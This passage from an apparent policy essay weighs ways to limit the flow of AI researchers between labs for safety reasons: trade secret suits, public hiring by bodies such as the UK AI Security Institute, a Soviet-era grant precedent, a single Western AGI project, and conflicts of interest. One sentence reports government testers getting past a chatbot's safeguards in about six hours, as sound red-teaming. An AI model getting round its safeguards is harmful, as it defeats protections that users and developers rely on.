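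Now suppose the lab cannot tell who took files and sues 30% of all departing researchers. Leaving then has an expected cost of $300,000 whether or not she takes files, so she stays. Someone who would gain $500,000 by moving still goes, but the threat of a suit gives him no reason to leave the files behind. Inaccurate suits therefore discourage moves much as a non-compete does, and do little to protect secrets.

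The engineer's own cost falls if her new employer pays her legal bills, which large labs can afford more easily than start-ups.

The two cases cannot show how often a suit dissuades someone from leaving. Hundreds of people moved from Apple to OpenAI, but many left before Apple sued, and nobody can count those who stayed because of the suit. OpenAI withdrew Li's offer before any court had decided whether he had stolen anything, which suggests that the new employer's reaction may matter as much as the engineer's.

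Researchers could study whether Apple's suit deterred moves by comparing Apple hardware engineers' moves to OpenAI with their moves to other companies, before and after 10 July 2026. If only moves to OpenAI fell, while OpenAI was still trying to hire as many of these engineers, that would suggest the suit deterred them. Researchers could also use Apple's logs to check whether later leavers copied fewer files. If copying fell and moves did not, the suit would have protected Apple's secrets with little effect on its staff's ability to change jobs.

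I expect trade secret suits to prevent fewer job moves than strict non-competes, because a non-compete can block a researcher who takes no secrets, while a well-aimed suit does not.

### How well suits would serve safety

Trade secret suits restrict researchers less than any other restraint that labs can impose on their own. A researcher who leaves her old lab's files and results behind can join a rival without waiting or asking permission, so she keeps most of the leverage that comes from being able to leave. The drawback for supporters of restraint is that these suits don't stop her from taking her skill to the rival.

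Suits are also better at stopping leaks of files than leaks of remembered ideas. A researcher who downloads a lab's code leaves a record, while one who describes the best data mixture to her new colleagues usually does not. The law can protect a secret that someone has memorised, but the old lab will rarely be able to prove that she passed it on. If many of a lab's most important methods can be explained in a short conversation, as Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed, suits will mostly succeed against people who copied files.

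Courts are usually slow, too. OpenAI made its enforceable promise almost nine months after Liu left Apple, and the trial will start about 18 months after he left. If the secret had been an AI result whose value to a rival halves every four months, one of the two rates assumed for garden leave, about 22% of its value would have remained at the time of the promise and only about 4% would remain at the trial. With a 12-month half-life, the figures would be 60% and 35%. By the time of the trial, the rival might have trained a new model with the method, and its engineers would still know the method even if a judge ordered the company to delete its files.

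xAI acted before Li started his new job, so the order against him came in time to keep the company's information from reaching a competitor. That may have done more for safety than a later victory over OpenAI would have. Lawsuits meant to slow the spread of dangerous methods should therefore focus mainly on catching copying early. Labs can do some of this without a court by restricting external drives and watching for unusual downloads before employees resign.

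A more basic problem is that trade secret suits, like non-competes, protect what is commercially valuable, whether or not it is dangerous, and the company decides when to enforce its rights. Apple can sue over a way of finishing metal, while a lab that has lost a dangerous method might not sue because it fears embarrassment, or might settle for money and let the rival keep the method. A court order would also do little against a foreign developer with no American business.

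Legislators could let a public body ask a court for a fast order to recover stolen files that describe a dangerous method, even if the owner preferred not to sue. The case would have to stay largely secret, because lawyers, experts and court staff would otherwise learn the method from the proceedings. The body would also need its own technical experts, since a lab could call any valuable secret dangerous to get the government's help against a competitor.

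Trade secret suits could also deter people from talking about a lab's conduct, since a worrying test result may be a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That protection does not cover a researcher who tells a journalist or an outside evaluator, or who reports conduct that is reckless but legal.

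Even a weak suit could do some of this harm. Davila allowed Apple to read private messages between two people in the search for evidence. A researcher who has criticised her lab to friends might reasonably fear that a suit over a few forgotten files would let its lawyers read those conversations. Labs could reduce that fear by promising in their contracts not to sue anyone who in good faith gives safety information to regulators or approved evaluators. They could still sue a researcher who took source code to a rival.

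## Government and national laboratories as alternative employers

A government can draw researchers away from competing AI labs by offering them jobs, which restricts no one's freedom. The effect on safety depends mostly on what the researchers do in those jobs.

A researcher could join an oversight body and test private labs' models. She could do safety research in a public institution, such as a university or a national laboratory. Or she could help build advanced AI in a state-backed project, which might replace the private labs or compete with them. These options would probably have quite different effects, though supporters of public hiring sometimes treat them as one idea.

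| What the researcher does | Speed of the frontier | Number of developers | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the labs' models | Slightly slower if tests delay releases | No change | Higher if labs fix what testers find |
| Public safety research | Little change, or faster if safer models are more useful | No change | Higher if labs adopt the results |
| Builds AI in a state project alongside the labs | Probably faster | One more | Depends on who runs the project |
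| Builds AI in a state project that replaces the labs | Faster or slower | Far fewer | Depends on who runs it and how rival states respond |

Oversight is arguably the government work most likely to make labs more careful, because a few testers can affect every lab whose models they examine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, said companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. But AISI has no regulatory power, so it can't require them to fix anything.

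Public safety research helps only if labs use it, and some of it is hard to do outside a lab because it needs very large training runs or full access to the best models' internal workings. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, later became its chief scientist, and has since decided to start a non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he writes that he once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, and that this was a "bad take". He argues that companies' safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outside researchers might find strategies that work.

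### Staff, pay and turnover

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. An older advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, from when it was called the AI Safety Institute, put the number at around 250, so AISI has either shrunk or changed how it counts staff. It gets £66 million a year, according to its *About* page.

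The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes most of its technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The top salary is worth about $195,000, while Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers start at $350,000, before shares. AISI also pays a pension contribution, worth about £21,600 a year at the top level. An earlier advert, copied on the job site Jobijoba, shows the same £145,000 ceiling in April 2025. Base pay has risen since then, but AISI cut its technical allowance by the same amount, so total pay at each level stayed the same while labs were offering some people nine-figure sums.

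The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP, a Washington think tank, put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP's cost model assumes a typical salary of $195,200 and a cost of about $350,000 per person before other overheads, contracts and computing power. IFP's allowances for those raise the cost to about $454,000 per person, so $15 million would pay for about 33 people.

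*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the government asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027. Under IFP's assumptions, that would pay for about 62 people. The same request would cut NIST's overall laboratory funding by about 14%, and NIST had already lost about 420 employees by May 2025.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The office pays its staff on EU civil service scales, so it has little ability to match an AI company's offer.

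Contractors run 16 of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so most laboratory staff are outside the federal pay scale. These laboratories employ tens of thousands of people and have some of the world's largest supercomputers, but only a small part of their work concerns frontier AI. In August 2026, Britain's Alan Turing Institute advertised a fixed-term post in its defence and national security programme at £45,505 to £51,241, about a third of AISI's top salary.

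These figures don't show how many ordinary staff leave each year, but turnover among leaders has been high, particularly in the United States. In April 2026, the government hired a director for the American centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, the White House reportedly planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

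AISI has changed leaders too. An interim director, Adam Beaumont, replaced Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, left her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving left for family reasons and remains an adviser. AISI has therefore lost its most senior technical people as full-time staff within a few months, but has kept some of their expertise.

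### How many researchers a public programme could hire

AISI's technical staff equal about 0.5% of the 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers that Zeki Data counted at ten AI companies. IFP thinks the American centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. That would pay for about 185 people, or 0.9% of the same total.

The United States could fund a much bigger programme. IFP calculates that it would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does to its own. At $454,000 a person, that would pay for about 1,870 people, or 9% of Zeki's count. But few senior researchers would come for $195,200. If the government instead offered $2 million a year, roughly what a lab might pay a well-rewarded researcher in salary and shares, $850 million would pay for at most 425 people, or 2% of Zeki's count,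 even if none of the money went on computing power.

These percentages exaggerate how many people the labs would lose, because public bodies also hire from universities, intelligence agencies and other companies. Davies, for example, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The labs are also growing quickly. If all ten companies added research and engineering staff at DeepMind's rate of 27% a year, they would gain 1,000 people in about nine weeks.

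Some researchers accept a large pay cut for public work. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time at AISI a "tour of duty". *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that public institutions should compete on intellectual freedom and public purpose. It cites evidence that researchers accept about 20% less pay for industry jobs that allow them to publish than for similar jobs that forbid it. Even that discount would close less than half of the gap between AISI's top salary and the bottom of Anthropic's base range, and it would not make up for shares.

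Overall, AI talent is still moving to companies. Schneier and Sanders cite a model of which researchers leave universities for industry, based on data from nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. A public programme would therefore have to keep young researchers as well as attract senior ones.

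A realistic government programme of a few hundred people could make a large difference to oversight, but it would barely reduce the AI companies' workforce. It could noticeably slow frontier AI development only if it hired people who were unusually hard to replace, and AI companies will pay the most for those people.

### Why hiring a few people could raise everyone else's pay

Public hiring increases competition for AI researchers and leaves fewer for private labs to hire. If a government hires 5% of the researchers these labs want, and no new ones are available in the short run, pay for the remaining 95% must rise until the labs no longer want more people than they can get.

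How far it rises depends on how much higher pay discourages the labs from hiring. If a 1% rise in pay makes them want only 0.5% fewer researchers, pay goes up by about 11%, and the labs spend 5% more in total on a smaller workforce. If a 1% rise makes them want 2% fewer, pay goes up by only 2.6%, and total spending falls by about 2.5%. (These responses are invented for illustration.)

Labs' demand is probably closer to the first case for now, because researchers' pay is small compared with the cost of computing power. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Schneier and Sanders. A company that has bought that much equipment will pay a lot for people who know how to use it. If AI takes over more of the researchers' work, labs can more easily do without them, and the second case will become more likely.

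A government employer that pays less than the AI labs will mostly attract people who care less about money, and many of them will come because they care about safety. The researchers who stay at the AI labs may then be easier to lure with higher pay, which would give rival labs more reason to offer it. The AI labs would also lose some of the staff most likely to object to a reckless release.

A government that wants to calm bidding for researchers would do better to reduce what labs gain from each hire, for instance by limiting how fast they may develop AI. It could also train more researchers, which would lower pay but might speed up frontier development.

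### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

The closest precedent for paying experts to stay out of dangerous work is the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create in 1992. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The center gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research, usually while they kept their posts at their old institutes.

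Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), to test whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work in such states. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

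The survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and far fewer would actually have moved. Grants were also not awarded at random, so the scientists who won them may have been more able or had better contacts in the West, and therefore had less reason to look to Iran anyway. The result is still evidence in the programme's favour, because it is in the direction the founders hoped for and has a simple explanation: people with a decent income at home are less tempted by a risky job abroad.

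A programme like this inevitably pays many people who would have stayed anyway. If 20% of scientists would consider leaving and everyone gets a grant, 80% of the money goes to the rest. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal spending for Congress, also found poor targeting in a related American programme run by the Energy Department. It reported in the late 2000s that more than half of the scientists on the projects it examined had claimed no weapons experience. Officials at some institutes said the money had helped them recruit younger scientists, so a programme meant to draw people out of weapons work may have helped keep weapons institutes going.

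A public AI programme could have similar problems. It might give grants to academics who never planned to join a lab, or to companies whose safety teams free other staff to work on capabilities. Britain's Alignment Project, which AISI runs, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. This funding may well produce useful research, but it keeps researchers from dangerous work only if they would otherwise have done some.

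The biggest difference between the Russian scientists and today's AI researchers is pay. A modest Western grant could greatly increase the income of a Russian physicist whose institute had stopped paying him properly, but a modest grant would be a huge pay cut for a frontier AI researcher. The Russian state had also largely stopped competing for its scientists, while frontier AI labs will raise their offers. And the alternative that worried Western governments was secret work for a hostile government, which most Russian scientists would have found frightening or shameful, whereas AI researchers who turn down public work can take a legal, prestigious job in San Francisco.

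The precedent would apply much better after mass layoffs. If investors lost faith in AI, or governments ordered a long pause, labs might dismiss thousands of people who know how to train powerful models. Less careful developers, including foreign ones, could then hire them cheaply. A government with a grant programme ready could keep many of them in safety research for much less than it would cost today.

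Public bodies could also now take on researchers who are on fully paid garden leave, if their labs allowed it. This would cost the public bodies almost nothing in salary, and some researchers who came for six months would probably stay.

### A single Western project

The most ambitious kind of public employment would bring the leading researchers into one project. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that around 2027 or 2028 the American government will take charge of building superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb. He imagines a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site, while the labs and cloud companies work closely with the government. He thinks private companies cannot protect their secrets from China, and that a technology this powerful needs a military-style chain of command.

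Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly, differ over whether private labs could keep developing the most advanced AI. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a large European institution to develop trustworthy AI, at an estimated cost of at least €30 billion over three years. American and Chinese companies would continue their own work, so the institution could add another developer near the frontier. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes one international institution with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, which would require every other developer to stop.

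A public project can also stay away from the frontier. Schneier and Sanders praise Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with open data and code, and whose makers don't aim for superintelligence. Such a project gives researchers a large model to study and adds little pressure to race, though anyone worried about the most capable models would still need access to those models to study them.

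In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, consider how a merger would affect racing, the security of the technology and the concentration of power. They tentatively conclude that a single project would be a mistake. Their main worry is that a merger would concentrate power even more than a market with a few private labs does, because the single project's leaders, or the government behind it, would control a technology that nobody else in the West had.

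They are less sure about security. A single project has fewer sites to protect and could get more help from intelligence agencies. But governments can also help several companies protect themselves, and a project of such obvious military importance might attract much more determined spies, who would get everything at once if they succeeded.

The effect on racing is just as uncertain. A merger would stop American labs from racing one another, since under a single management none would gain by releasing a model first. But China might react by spending heavily on its own national project. Two governments could also find it easier to negotiate limits if each controlled all of its country's frontier development.

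Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much a sharper race between states could matter. With three racers, a lab will accept a month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3%. With two, the threshold falls to about 4.3%, which makes caution considerably easier. But if those two are national projects, and each government thinks a head start would be twice as decisive because falling behind would threaten its security, the threshold rises back to 8% and almost all of the improvement disappears. Gan modelled companies rather than states, and the doubling is an assumption, but governments that compare AI to the atomic bomb could easily believe something similar.

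A merged project would help most if it had a large lead and a government willing to use that lead to improve safety, and least if the merger convinced China that it had to hurry. Because a merger is very hard to reverse, supporters should want an agreement with China, or at least a believable plan for one, before recommending it.

A single project would be the strictest hiring restraint, because no other employer in the participating countries could bid for researchers. Anyone who objected to the project's conduct could only stay, leave frontier AI or go abroad. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a secret project might exclude many foreign researchers now working in the San Francisco labs. Less careful developers elsewhere would probably hire some of them.

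### Moving between government and labs

Public bodies need people who have trained frontier models, so they have to recruit from the companies they examine. AISI's leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees of these companies know what questions to ask and are harder to mislead, but they can also bring their old employer's assumptions with them, as Irving admits he did.

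Someone who has worked on a large training run can guess some of the information that companies don't share with AISI. According to The New York Times, AISI researchers do not receive information about how companies train their best models, while AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their general methods but keep the details to themselves.

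Shares create the clearest conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, co-founder and chair of AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. A stake worth $1 million at the first valuation would be worth $225 million at the second, or less if the company had issued new shares since. Selling removed the conflict, but few researchers could afford to give up gains that large, and many would refuse a public job that required it. A government could let recruits move their shares into a diversified fund without an immediate tax bill, as the United States already does for some officials.

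Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to deal with. An official earning £145,000 who hopes to join a lab for ten times as much has a reason not to annoy it. This doesn't always make her lenient, since she might try to impress the lab by finding every flaw in its models. But she may still be reluctant to recommend that the government delay a release, which could cost the lab a lot of money. Public bodies could reassign staff who start discussing a job with a company they are evaluating, and have a second team check the most important findings.

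A long ban on joining a lab after government service would remove more of the temptation but could stop people from entering government at all. A researcher who leaves a $2 million job for AISI's top salary gives up about $3.6 million over two years. If she then had to wait an unpaid year before returning to a lab, the total cost to her would be about $5.6 million. A short, paid wait would do less damage to recruitment and still allow some of what she had learned about other companies' models to go out of date.

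Political pressure can compromise an oversight body even if none of its staff want to join a lab. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the American centre had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Publishing test results on a fixed schedule, with only dangerous details removed, would make interference easier to spot. It would also give researchers who value publication another reason to accept the centre's pay.
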